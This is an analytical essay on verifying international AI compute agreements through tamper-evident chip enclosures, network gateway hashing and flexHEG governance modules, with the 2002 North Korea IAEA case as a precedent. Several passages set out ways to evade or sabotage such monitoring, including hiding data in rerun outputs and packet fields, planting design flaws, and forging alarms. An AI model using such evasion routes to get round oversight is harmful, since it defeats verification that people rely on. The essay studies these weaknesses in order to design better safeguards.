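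Nobody doubted that North Korea had cut the IAEA's seals in December 2002, but *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) still concluded only that the agency was "unable to verify" that no diversion had taken place.

The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had warned North Korea that removing the seals would itself violate its safeguards agreement. Tampering was therefore a breach separate from diversion. An AI agreement could likewise make opening an enclosure a violation in itself, so that the other parties would not need to prove what the accelerators computed afterwards.

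### North Korea, 2002 to 2006

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze a reactor and several related plants at Yongbyon, and the IAEA kept inspectors in the country to monitor the freeze. The IAEA's report describes how the arrangement collapsed in December 2002. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* covers the IAEA's referral of the case to the UN Security Council and the restart of the reactor. The International Peace Institute (2010) gives the dates of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test.

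| Date | Event | Time since the first seals were cut |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras | 9 days before |
| 21 December | North Korea cuts most of the seals at the Yongbyon reactor | – |
| 22 December | It cuts the seals at the pond that holds the reactor's spent fuel | 1 day |
| 23–24 December | It removes seals at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants | 2–3 days |
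| 30 December | ElBaradei reports to the IAEA's board | 9 days |
| 31 December | The last inspectors leave | 10 days |
| 6 January 2003 | The board considers the report and passes a resolution | 16 days |
| 10 January | North Korea declares its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20 days |
| 12 February | The board finds "further non-compliance" and refers the case to the Security Council | 53 days |
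| 27 February | US officials confirm that the reactor is running again | 68 days |
| 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear weapon for the first time | Over 3 years |

The system worked very well for establishing facts. Inspectors saw North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. According to the IAEA's account of their departure, the inspectors brought home the cut metal seals and the recordings from all 15 cameras. When North Korea removed the seals at the pond, which held some 8,000 fuel rods containing a significant amount of plutonium, the IAEA (2002) announced it publicly the same day. The board could therefore debate what to do without first arguing about what had happened.

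The reports could not keep the reactor off. They also stopped once the inspectors had gone, so the agency could no longer say what was happening to the fuel rods. The seals had never covered everything, either. In October 2002 the IAEA had asked North Korea about an American claim that it had a secret uranium enrichment programme, and received no direct answer. Seals at Yongbyon could not have revealed such a programme, just as a governance module reveals nothing about accelerators without one.

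In Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, the government also complains about the deadline, calling it an "ultimatum" to carry out the board's resolution within a few weeks or face the Security Council. A fixed deadline gives honest states a reason to answer promptly, but it can also give a state that is already preparing to leave an excuse to do so.

North Korea cheated openly, writing to the IAEA nine days before it cut the first seals. Reporting is weakest against such a state, and the case is weak evidence about governments that obey a treaty because they fear inspectors would catch them. Still, early warning was not enough to stop North Korea. Other states had over three years between the broken seals and the first nuclear test, but the sanctions resolutions that the International Peace Institute describes came only after testing had begun. An automatic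 shutdown might have given other states more time, if North Korea had ever agreed to one.

### Is evidence of tampering enough for accelerators?

Ansari bases the case for tamper evidence on who the attackers are. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly attack the software, which existing chip security can in principle handle. A well-funded criminal group could physically attack a few chips, for example by disturbing the voltage while the chip checks a licence. States have laboratories that can rewire a chip's circuits with an ion beam, but Ansari thinks it is economically implausible that they would do this to thousands of chips one by one.

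The enclosure therefore only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminals, and to leave traces if a state attacks its own chips. Inspectors could find those traces by examining the hardware, cutting open sample chips, or checking their findings against a chip registry. Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres as possible today, but not off-switches.

This argument addresses how strong the barrier must be, but not what the module should do once someone has broken through. Ansari rates off-switches as a strong fit for a multilateral treaty, so the paper only partly supports a report-only design. Ansari also thinks a state's more serious option is to plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would spread through an entire production run. Tamper evidence would not address this threat, because nobody would need to open an enclosure to exploit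 the weakness, so doing so might leave no broken seal.

The difference in scale also complicates the comparison with the IAEA. If every accelerator in a cluster of 200,000 had its own seal, the cluster would have seven times as many seals as the agency verified worldwide in 2021. The IAEA has about 275 inspectors who regularly work in the field, or roughly one for every hundred seals verified that year. At the same rate, the cluster would need about 2,000 inspectors. Sealing whole racks of 72 accelerators instead would require fewer than 2,800 seals, about a tenth of the number the agency verified that year.

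Random sampling helps even more. If a fraction *p* of the seals is broken, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When 1% are broken, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, however large the cluster. In a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, 1% is 2,000. A state that opened only 20 would probably escape notice, but it could not do much frontier training with them. Inspectors can therefore cope with the number of accelerators, provided that they can choose freely which ones to examine and can recognise an opened enclosure.

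Speed is a more serious objection. North Korea had to restart a reactor, and a state with spent fuel still has to extract the plutonium and build a weapon, but an accelerator's owner can use it for forbidden work immediately. North Korea's case took 53 days to go from the first cut seals to the referral to the Security Council. In that time, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could run for about twelve times the GPU-hours in Meta's Llama 3 records. A module can raise the alarm within minutes, but that saves little time if the finding still takes seven weeks.

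Inspectors would also find it harder to recover from a gap in the record. If a seal breaks on a store of fuel rods, they can return and count the rods. They can count accelerators too, but a finished computation leaves no material to count or weigh. Electricity records might show that the accelerators were running during the gap, but not what they computed. The parties would therefore need either an unbroken record or a rule for hardware with a gap in its record, such as powering it off until they can verify it again.

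### Recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster

One way to keep an unbroken record is to monitor the cables instead of the chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" at the points where a data centre connects to the outside world. The accelerators run as usual, and nothing in the design halts them. It works as follows:

1. Network taps on the cables compute hashes of all the data going in and out.
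2. The hashes go to the verifier, the party checking compliance. An optical splitter gives the data centre's owner an identical copy, so the owner can confirm that no business secrets leave with them.
3. The owner stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
4. At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them.
5. The owner sends that data to a secure facility, where computers rerun the work and check that it produces the same hashes. The verifier learns the result but does not see the data.

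Neither side has to trust a chip that the other side made. The splitters are simple optical parts that both sides can inspect, and each side can check the other's devices by comparing outputs. The gateway also overwrites unused fields in the data packets and sends the packets on at fixed times, because an owner could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the timing.

A matching hash proves that the owner has produced the same data that crossed the cable. If the rerun also matches, the verifier has good evidence that the cluster did the work the owner declared. Under the same sampling formula used for seals, 3,200 random challenges give the verifier a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports 0.1% of the records.

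Some failures are more informative than others. In the related system that Cankaya describes, an owner who cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the challenge outright, and the verifier does not have to show why the data are missing. If the data match the hash but the rerun gives a different output, the owner may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to investigate. Computers from rival parties carry out the check, and if their results differ, no result leaves the facility until someone finds out why.

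The taps cannot detect a secret computation that stays inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues aim to prevent its results from getting out, and they leave other checks to establish that the cluster had no spare capacity. The secure facility would have to determine separately whether the declared work was permitted.

Even the results could carry hidden data out. AI models often give slightly different outputs when rerun, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations, and an owner can hide information in them. The paper estimates the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). At that rate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and making outputs exactly repeatable would largely remove the leak. Until then, the record is much better at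 catching large undeclared data transfers than at stopping someone who takes data out slowly. It also depends on guards and inspectors to make sure the building has no other way to send data out.

Storage is cheap. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the owner would keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which they estimate is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The device does not exist yet. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. They expect specialised hardware to close that gap because other engineers have already built the main components for uses such as monitoring stock exchanges. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

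The verifier receives the hashes almost at once but learns nothing about the work from them until it issues a challenge. How long that takes depends on how often it issues challenges and how much work each hash covers. If one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would mean rerunning a month's work. Cankaya sees some benefit in checking late, because a cheat would have to fool software that nobody has written yet. That helps against an owner who wants to stay in the agreement for years, but much less against a model that could cause harm within a week of its training, because the accelerators would have kept running while the verifier waited for the result.

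## How often would the alarm be wrong, and what would a wrong shutdown cost?

An automatic shutdown avoids the delays of a report-only design by acting on every alarm, including false ones. Nobody knows how many false alarms there would be, because no fleet of governance modules has a published false-alarm record. Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives among their 25 design goals for flexHEG but give no number. Any estimate has to start from assumptions, and it is useful to find out which of them matter.

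### An estimate from assumed numbers

Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators, each with its own module, and a module raises a false alarm once in 100 years of operation on average. The fleet then produces 1,000 false alarms a year, or 2.7 a day. Suppose also that someone tampers with one module a year and that the sensors detect 95% of tampering. Let *T* be the number of cases of tampering in a year, *d* the chance of detecting each one, and *F* the number of false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is then

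*dT* / (*dT* + *F*) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

Even if each sensor gave a false alarm only once a century, the people on duty would handle more than a thousand false alarms for each real one, because there are 100,000 sensors and almost nobody is tampering.

The false-alarm rate is the least certain of these assumptions. The example assumes one false alarm per hundred module-years, or 876,000 hours. *FFTrainer* (2025), which describes a way to restart training quickly after a fault, puts the mean time between failures of most commodity GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, so the example has a module giving a false alarm about a tenth as often as a GPU breaks. That seems plausible for a few simple sensors, but the rate also has to include false alarms caused by flat batteries and careless technicians. At one false alarm per ten module-years, the fleet would have 27 a day and only 0.01% of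 alarms would be real. At one per thousand module-years, it would have two a week and 0.9% of alarms would be real.

Technicians may well cause more false alarms than sensors. At the interruption rate in Meta's Llama 3 records, about one per 50,000 GPU-hours, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have 12 or 13 faults a year. If one fault in ten required someone to open the enclosure, the fleet's 1,389 racks would need about 1,750 authorised openings a year. If technicians mishandled 1% of those, they would cause 17 or 18 false alarms a year. The sensors would cause about 14, assuming one module per rack and the same rate of one false alarm per module per century.

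Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure after closing it. They suggest installing more accelerators than the owner needs, so that a rack can keep working after a few fail. This is easier in Nvidia's NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grid that links Google's chips, where one failed device complicates routing for the others.

The other assumption, one case of tampering a year, describes a quiet period. If intruders opened 100 modules a year, about 9% of alarms would be real. A state trying to free its whole fleet from the modules' control would set off far more alarms, and their number would be much better evidence of tampering than any single alarm. With an average of 2.7 false alarms a day, chance alone should produce ten or more in a day only about once in five years. This estimate assumes that false alarms are independent, and some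 won't be.

### How often large training runs already stop

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning the accelerators combine their results after every step and none can continue until all have finished. One failed component can therefore halt the whole job, and the companies that run such jobs have measured how often this happens.

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 is the usual baseline. It had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Software restarted the job automatically, so more than 90% of the time still went into useful training. With eight GPUs per server, the rate was 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

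Meta has since done better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job spent 95% to 97% of its time training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time training.

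Bigger clusters fail more often. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, a number they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. Their own rate of 2.3 would give a failure only every 50 minutes if failures grew in proportion to the number of servers. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites one of under half an hour for network links alone, even if each link lasts five years on average. Such a cluster should therefore have between 29 and 80 interruptions a day even without a governance module.

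An operator would hardly notice 2.7 false alarms a day, which would add 3% to 10% to the existing interruptions, if it could treat a halted accelerator like a broken one. When a GPU breaks, Meta swaps in one of the few spares it keeps on standby and restarts the job without asking anyone's permission. If the module stops only its own accelerator, the operator can do the same, however long the investigation takes. But if the alarm stops the whole job until an inspector or a foreign government clears it, the interruption lasts as long as the clearance takes.

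The design of the training software also affects how much training time a wrong shutdown wastes. Salpekar and colleagues found that an ordinary restart at this scale takes up to 10 minutes. Reconnecting the GPUs to each other takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs, and the first training step afterwards can take several minutes. Losing 10 minutes out of every 18 leaves 44% of the time for training.

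Their remedy is to divide the cluster into replicas, groups of several thousand GPUs that each hold a copy of the model and train on different data. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others continue training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, which they calculate would raise useful training time to 80%. A module that halted one GPU by mistake would also disrupt such a cluster much less.

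### Pricing a wrong shutdown

A wrong shutdown can force the operator to repeat work, leave accelerators idle, or require replacing them. The comparison below uses assumed values of $3 for an hour of one accelerator's time and $40,000 for a replacement. Both are round numbers, and the results scale directly with them.

Repeated work is usually the smallest cost of a wrong shutdown. A training job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, and resumes from the latest one after a failure. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, a halt at a random moment loses five minutes of work on average. On 100,000 accelerators, that is 8,300 accelerator-hours, or $25,000.

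The cost of idle time depends mostly on how much stops:

| What stops | Assumed duration | Accelerator-hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 day | 24 | $72 |
| A rack of 72 | 1 day | 1,728 | $5,184 |
| A job on 100,000, with replicas | 3 minutes | 5,000 | $15,000 |
| A job on 100,000, with an ordinary restart | 10 minutes | 16,667 | $50,000 |
| A site of 100,000 | 1 day | 2.4 million | $7.2 million |

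The range spans a factor of 100,000, far wider than any plausible disagreement about the price of an accelerator. Sealing whole racks does not by itself raise the expected loss. If a rack's module has the same false-alarm rate as a single accelerator's, each false alarm stops 72 times as many accelerators, but there are 1/72 as many false alarms. But a larger enclosure has more wall and probably more sensors, so its false-alarm rate would be somewhat higher.

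Suppose any alarm shut down the whole site until people had cleared it. With 2.7 false alarms a day and a day to clear each one, the site would run only about 6% of the time, because at least one investigation would nearly always be open. If people could clear each alarm in an hour, the site would run 89% of the time. Nobody would accept this rule for a commercial data centre unless false alarms were much rarer than in this example.

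Permanent disablement makes false alarms much more expensive, even when each one stops only one accelerator. A thousand false alarms a year would destroy $40 million worth of accelerators, while halting the same thousand for a day each would cost $72,000. The fleet would lose 1% of its accelerators a year, or about 5% over five years. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that the burden on developers would be significant if it raised costs by 1–2% in typical circumstances, or by 5% where regulation requires the device. Accelerators are only part of a data centre's cost, but replacing those lost to false alarms would still account for most of that 5%, before adding the cost of the modules.

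### What banks' security modules suggest

Banks' hardware security modules are the nearest thing to a field trial of automatic erasure. The current US standard for them, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. According to Fortanix, a security vendor, Level 4 of the previous version, FIPS 140-2, requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the secrets inside. The level also requires protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages, because attackers can use both to make a circuit malfunction. *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, from another vendor, Utimaco, lists similar environmental protection and multi-factor authentication for the current version.

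At Level 4, the device has to monitor its temperature and voltage while it runs. At Level 3, the manufacturer can instead show by testing that abnormal conditions do not compromise the device. When a monitored device's temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, the standard accepts either a shutdown or an erasure of keys. A thermometer cannot distinguish an attacker with a heat gun from a broken air conditioner, so a monitored device will sometimes shut down or erase its keys when nobody has attacked it. That mistake is a nuisance if the device only shuts down, but erasure loses the keys.

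IBM's modules give an idea of what triggers erasure. Its 4758 was the first product to reach the top level of the original FIPS 140-1. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the card erased its secrets whenever it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive cold or heat. For the later 4769, IBM specifies 5 to 40°C in operation and −34 to 60°C during shipping. These are handling limits for customers, so the temperatures that trigger erasure may be more extreme.

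The 4769's batteries supply a nominal 3.0 volts, according to its security policy (IBM, 2021). The card gives a low-battery warning below 2.75 volts, and IBM counts the batteries as dead below 2.0 volts, so a careful owner has time to replace them. The card also monitors its removal from the host computer and keeps a lasting record of it, even if a technician pulled out the wrong card by mistake.

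The policy for the newer 4770 (IBM, 2023) treats faults and tampering quite differently. If a self-test fails, the module stops all output until someone resets it, and error-correcting codes repair accidental bit flips in its key storage. If the hardware detects tampering, it erases the keys without involving the main firmware, and the module becomes inoperable. No software filters out mistaken readings first. The module also keeps the key that unlocks its other keys in battery-backed memory, so losing both mains and battery power should have much the same effect as an erasure, whatever the cause.

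None of this gives a false-alarm rate. There seem to be no public counts of accidental erasures, although banks would presumably have stopped buying the devices if they failed often. The banks' experience may also understate the risk of false alarms on AI hardware. The 4769 draws at most about 23 watts, roughly a fiftieth of what an Nvidia B200 gives off, so its temperature sensors operate in much easier conditions.

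A bank can also recover from an accidental erasure more easily than the owner of a governance module could. The 4770 lets its owner store encrypted copies of working keys elsewhere, so a bank that loses a module can load them into another. A governance module's signing key should have no copy, because anyone who held one could forge reports. After an erasure, the parties would have to inspect the accelerator and issue a new key before anyone could trust the module's reports again.

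### Voting among sensors

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have a similar problem, since a needless emergency stop is expensive and a missed one can be disastrous. Engineers often measure the same quantity through three separate channels, each with its own sensor and wiring, and stop the plant only if at least two indicate danger.

Suppose each of the three channels gives false alarms at a rate λ, and a false reading lasts for time τ before it clears or someone repairs the channel. Any of the three can fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 3λ. The plant stops only if one of the other two also fails within τ, which has a probability of about 2λτ. Spurious shutdowns therefore occur at a rate of about 3λ × 2λτ = 6λ²τ.

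If each channel gives one false alarm per 100 years and each false reading lasts a day, a fleet of 100,000 modules would have about one spurious shutdown every six years. With three sensors, Petrie and Aarne's proposal to let each one trigger the response independently would instead produce three times as many false alarms as a single sensor.

Voting has a price in missed detections. If a channel misses tampering with probability *q*, and the channels fail independently, a system that responds to any one of three misses it with probability *q*³. A system that needs two out of three misses it with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. For *q* = 5%, the arrangements compare as follows:

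| Arrangement | False shutdowns a year in 100,000 modules | Tampering missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3,000 | 0.0125% |
| Two out of three | 0.16 | 0.725% |

On these figures, two-out-of-three voting gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer intrusions than a single sensor, but it misses 58 times as many intrusions as letting any one of the three sensors trigger the response. The figures also overstate how well voting performs, because they assume that all three channels have a fair chance of detecting the same intrusion. A narrow drill may disturb only the piece of mesh that it passes through. If only one channel covers that piece, the other two will outvote it every time. For voting to work, three meshes would have to overlap everywhere in a wall that also has to let out a kilowatt of heat.

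Technicians can fix a faulty reactor channel within hours or days, but repairing a governance module's sensors would mean breaking its seal. Suppose a false reading never clears, and the module keeps counting the faulty sensor's vote. Over five years, about 690 of the 100,000 modules would then have two faulty sensors and shut down by mistake. With a single sensor each, nearly 4,900 would do so, which makes the improvement sevenfold rather than several thousandfold. The designer could have the circuit disregard a sensor that has been stuck for a day while the others read normally, but the module would then have to rely on the remaining two.

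### Causes that several sensors share

The voting formula assumes that the channels fail independently. But when a cooling system breaks down, all three temperature sensors correctly register the rise in temperature, and together they trigger a false tampering alarm. Adding a fourth sensor wouldn't help, because it would register the same rise.

Reliability engineers often describe this with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause also affects the other channels. The rate of false shutdowns becomes roughly 6λ²τ + βλ. If β is 5%, shared causes would produce 50 false shutdowns a year in the example fleet, about 300 times as many as independent causes. Once a design has voting, adding more sensors of the same kind helps very little, and it is better to work on reducing β.

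A single fault can also trigger many modules at once. Cooling accounted for only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified on their 32,000-GPU job, and thermal interfaces and their sensors for one more. But that count does not show how many accelerators grew hot each time. If one cooling breakdown triggered the modules on 5,000 accelerators, a day's halt would cost $360,000, while permanent disablement would destroy $200 million worth of hardware. Batteries could also trigger many modules together, since batteries in modules installed in the same month will tend to run low in the same season.

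Reactor designers reduce shared failures by giving channels separate power supplies and cable routes, and by having them measure different physical quantities. A governance module could similarly pause the accelerator when the temperature is abnormal, and erase keys or disable hardware only when the mesh also breaks, so that a cooling failure would cause only a temporary halt. But an intruder who bypassed the mesh would trigger only the pause, however strongly the other sensors reacted.

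### When the software misjudges permitted work

Errors about rule violations need a separate calculation because they depend on the number and kind of jobs, not on years of operation. Suppose the fleet runs 1,000 jobs a day and the guarantee processors wrongly flag 0.1% of them, or one a day. If one job a year breaks the rules and the software has a 90% chance of catching it, about 0.25% of flags are correct. The result for sensors is similar, but each mistake about a job stops many more accelerators. Holding a job that occupies 1,000 accelerators for a day of review costs $72,000, a thousand times as much as having one accelerator halted by a faulty sensor.

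Voting among the three guarantee processors that Petrie and Aarne propose would do little to prevent false alarms caused by the processors' instructions. All three would run the same instructions, so they would make the same mistake, and they would make it again whenever the developer repeated the job.

The frequency of false alarms depends heavily on the kind of rule. A limit on total operations can cause false alarms only near the limit. If the processor estimates operations from power consumption and may be off by 5%, a developer can avoid them by keeping a run more than 5% below the limit. A rule against a type of training, such as reinforcement learning, has no such margin, because an unusual but lawful experiment of any size could resemble a forbidden one. Petrie and Aarne expect software to recognise forbidden training from general patterns in the code and hardware activity, so the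 number of false alarms would depend on how designers tune the software.

Clearing a false accusation may also require the developer to reveal what the job was, which the system was meant to avoid. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead build a small, harmless job that triggers the same mistake. This would show that the classifier can be wrong, but not that it was wrong about the original job.

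They also propose checking old logs with updated classifiers. At the assumed error rate, an updated classifier run on three years of records would flag about 1,100 legitimate jobs at once. A halt would be useless for jobs that finished long ago, so this check only makes sense with human review.

Another of their options would avoid classification by letting developers reach the accelerators only through a software framework that cannot express forbidden operations. This would remove a source of false positives, but developers would have to adapt their work to the framework, and some lawful research might not fit.

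Hardware faults can also look like cheating. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor recompute a random portion of the accelerator's results and compare the answers. An honest owner could fail that check because of silent data corruption, which means arithmetic errors that a chip makes without warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during the 54 days of Llama 3 records, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

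In Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of the 678 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive numbers out of the model's two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Meta now also runs identical training steps on different servers, with all sources of randomness switched off, and looks for a server whose results differ.

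A governance scheme could use that test. If the mismatches follow one server from job to job, a bad chip is probably the cause, but if they follow one job from server to server, the job itself should be investigated. The test needs time and access to several machines, so a module that halts at the first mismatch would do so before anyone could run the test.

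## Could a rival trigger the shutdown on purpose?

Flat batteries and broken air conditioners can set off false alarms by accident. A rival could also set one off deliberately (a forged alarm) to shut accelerators down or to get their owner accused of cheating.

The designers of these systems have mostly worried about an owner who wants to keep using accelerators against the rules. In *flexHEG*, a talk about the concept, David Dalrymple (known as Davidad) wants a chip under physical attack to "fail bricked", so that it can never compute again. This is a good defence against an owner who hopes to free the chip from its rules, but it would help a saboteur, who could permanently disable the chip by triggering this response.

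Davidad wants owners to be able to trust that the hardware will stop their work only under openly disclosed policies, and that the governing authority has no secret way to shut them down. Petrie similarly says that attackers must not be able to use his embedded off-switch to block legitimate work. How well a design can meet these goals depends on which part of it the saboteur attacks.

### From one enclosure to a whole fleet

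Nobody has yet deployed a flexHEG module for a saboteur to attack, so these estimates rest on the published designs:

| Route | Who could use it | Likely reach | Could investigators identify the culprit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the sensors | Someone at or near the site | One enclosure, or a whole hall if its cooling or power fails | Sometimes, from cameras and access records |
| Corrupting an insider | A state or criminal group that can bribe, threaten or recruit staff | A few racks for a technician, the whole fleet for someone with access to signing keys | Often the insider, seldom the sponsor |
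| Compromising the guarantee processor | An intelligence service, or a party to the design or manufacture | Every module with the same flaw | Rarely |
| Withholding a signature or licence | Whoever holds a necessary key, or anyone who can destroy it or cut the link | Every accelerator that depends on that key | Easily if the holder refuses, less easily if the key or link fails |

Sensors are the most accessible target, but forging their alarms is a poor way to do large-scale damage unnoticed. In a fleet of 100,000 modules with 1,000 innocent false alarms a year, the yearly total typically varies by about 32, so a saboteur could add some 60 forged alarms without making the year look unusual. If each halted an accelerator for a day, the damage would be $4,320 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. If each destroyed a $40,000 accelerator, it would be $2.4 million. Neither loss would delay a national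 AI programme. To do serious harm this way, a saboteur would have to cause so many alarms that the total was clearly abnormal, although the saboteur might still not be identified.

A saboteur could get round that limit by targeting equipment that many enclosures share. One cooling failure could trigger thousands of modules and plausibly pass for an accident. The damage would then depend on how the modules respond. Petrie suggests that his security blocks could include circuits that detect attempts to disrupt the chip and then reset its usage allowance. A saboteur could stop the chip by triggering these circuits, but a new licence would restart it.

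Insiders in the factory could prepare sabotage years ahead. Aarne and Petrie propose checking factory staff for links to intelligence agencies and keeping a representative of each major bloc on site. They would also give each customer a random selection of devices, so that a bloc that had tampered with one batch could not direct it to a rival. Inspectors would test about one finished device in a thousand. If saboteurs had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one, and if they had altered 5,000, over 99%. These tests compare devices with the approved design, so they would miss a flaw in the design itself.

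Such a flaw in the guarantee processor would have the widest effect. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might plant one to sabotage accelerators, either openly, with a signal or timer that triggers the disruption, or subtly, with unpredictable errors that slow development. They compare the subtle version to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Subtle sabotage could be very hard to recognise, since Meta's engineers sometimes needed days to trace even accidental numerical errors.

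A corrupted processor could also make an honest developer look guilty. FlexHEG processors add up each other's operation counts, so one that reported too high a count could push the total for a lawful training run over the limit. The other processors would then halt the run, even though they were working correctly.

Davidad is optimistic about closing the software route. He cites HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can use formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) to write software with no exploitable bugs. He is less sure that engineers can secure hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks. If he is right, software attacks, which have the widest reach, may become harder over time, while sensors remain open to disturbance. Formal verification also doesn't help when somebody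 withholds a chip's licence, because the software is working correctly when it stops the chip.

### Two processors that must agree

In the duplicated design, each bloc supplies one of two guarantee processors, and the device may lock if they disagree. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could still be viable even if duplication raised the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of an accelerator's price. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the device too, as long as they believed the blocs would not collude.

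Duplication makes it hard to let forbidden work through, because both processors would have to approve it. But either bloc can stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Suppose each processor has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that someone can exploit, and that the flaws are independent. The chance that both have a flaw is 0.01%, while the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. Adding the second processor therefore makes secret cheating a hundred times less likely and sabotage about twice as likely.

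Petrie and Aarne propose using several guarantee processors from different manufacturers, but acknowledge in a footnote that this may increase the risk of someone using a single compromised processor to sabotage the chip. Majority voting among three processors reduces that risk, since a saboteur would need flaws in two of them (a 0.03% chance on the same assumptions). But the blocs would have to find a third manufacturer that neither suspected of favouring the other. Voting also works only if a compromised processor can do nothing worse than vote wrongly. If data must pass through each processor in turn, any one of them can halt the accelerator by refusing to forward the data, whatever the other two decide.

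Both processors follow the same specification, so investigators might be able to identify the faulty one by running the logged inputs through an independent copy and checking whose output was wrong. But a fault triggered by a timer might not recur, and the manufacturer could always claim the fault was an accidental defect.

The part that compares the two outputs needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several, each from a different bloc. If every layer could trigger a shutdown, every bloc could again cause one.

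Their proposal that each bloc build the enclosures for the other's accelerators has a similar weakness. It excludes processors from the swap, but a builder could restrict its rival in much the same way by making an enclosure's sensors oversensitive, without needing access to the chips. The swap therefore makes more sense for tamper-evident enclosures, which have no automatic response to trigger.

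### Who has to sign

Licences and rule updates need signatures, and the number required determines who can abuse them. Suppose *n* parties hold keys and any *k* signatures are enough. Then *k* parties acting together can push through a harmful update, and *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block a signature that the accelerators need to keep running. With five parties:

| Signatures required | Parties needed to approve | Parties needed to block |
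|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so any change that makes one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. Petrie would have several independent parties sign licences together, so that a thief who stole one key could not use it alone. But if every signature is necessary, any one party can stop the chips. He also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from both theft and refusal. If each key covered 5,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000, losing one key would stop 5% of the fleet.

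Aarne and Petrie reduce the trade-off by requiring different numbers of signatures for different decisions. In their basic configuration, every approver (probably major states or blocs) must sign a new ruleset, so nobody can impose a restriction on a rival without its consent. But devices lock down when their ruleset expires, so a single approver could shut them all down, or threaten to, by refusing to sign the next one. To prevent this, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current ruleset.

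If extensions need a majority of the three blocs, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Letting a single bloc grant extensions removes that threat, but a bloc could then publicly approve a stricter ruleset, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in some of its data centres.

The other parties would struggle to rule out a deliberate shutdown by a rival. A signature proves that its owner signed, but Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a party did not sign something would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds that party's key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the signing devices could number everything they sign and refuse conflicting extensions, though they leave the details to further research.

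Requiring all approvers to agree on new rules is slow and limits the rules to those the most risk-tolerant approver would accept. A supermajority could act faster, but it could also vote to throttle a type of chip used mainly by one state, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

Under one arrangement for operating licences, a signature from any one of several major states is enough, so all of them would have to refuse before anyone's accelerators stopped. This gives very good protection against sabotage by refusal, and the licence is still useful against thieves and smugglers. But it is nearly useless against a signatory that breaks the agreement, because each signing state could keep licensing its own accelerators whatever it did with them.

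Making expiry less drastic would also reduce the leverage of anyone threatening to withhold a signature. A device whose rules have expired could fall back to what Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset, which permits only limited work, such as small computations or running models the authorities have already approved. A withheld signature would then stop frontier research, but a hospital's image-reading software might keep running. They consider a baseline ruleset very hard to build into early versions. Petrie and Aarne add that if the fallback had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

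Davidad would let a quorum of approvers change the quorum, and let updates permanently rule out certain future policies. Governments could use such updates to give up the power to restrict particular kinds of work. This would protect owners from a harmful new rule but not from a missing signature.

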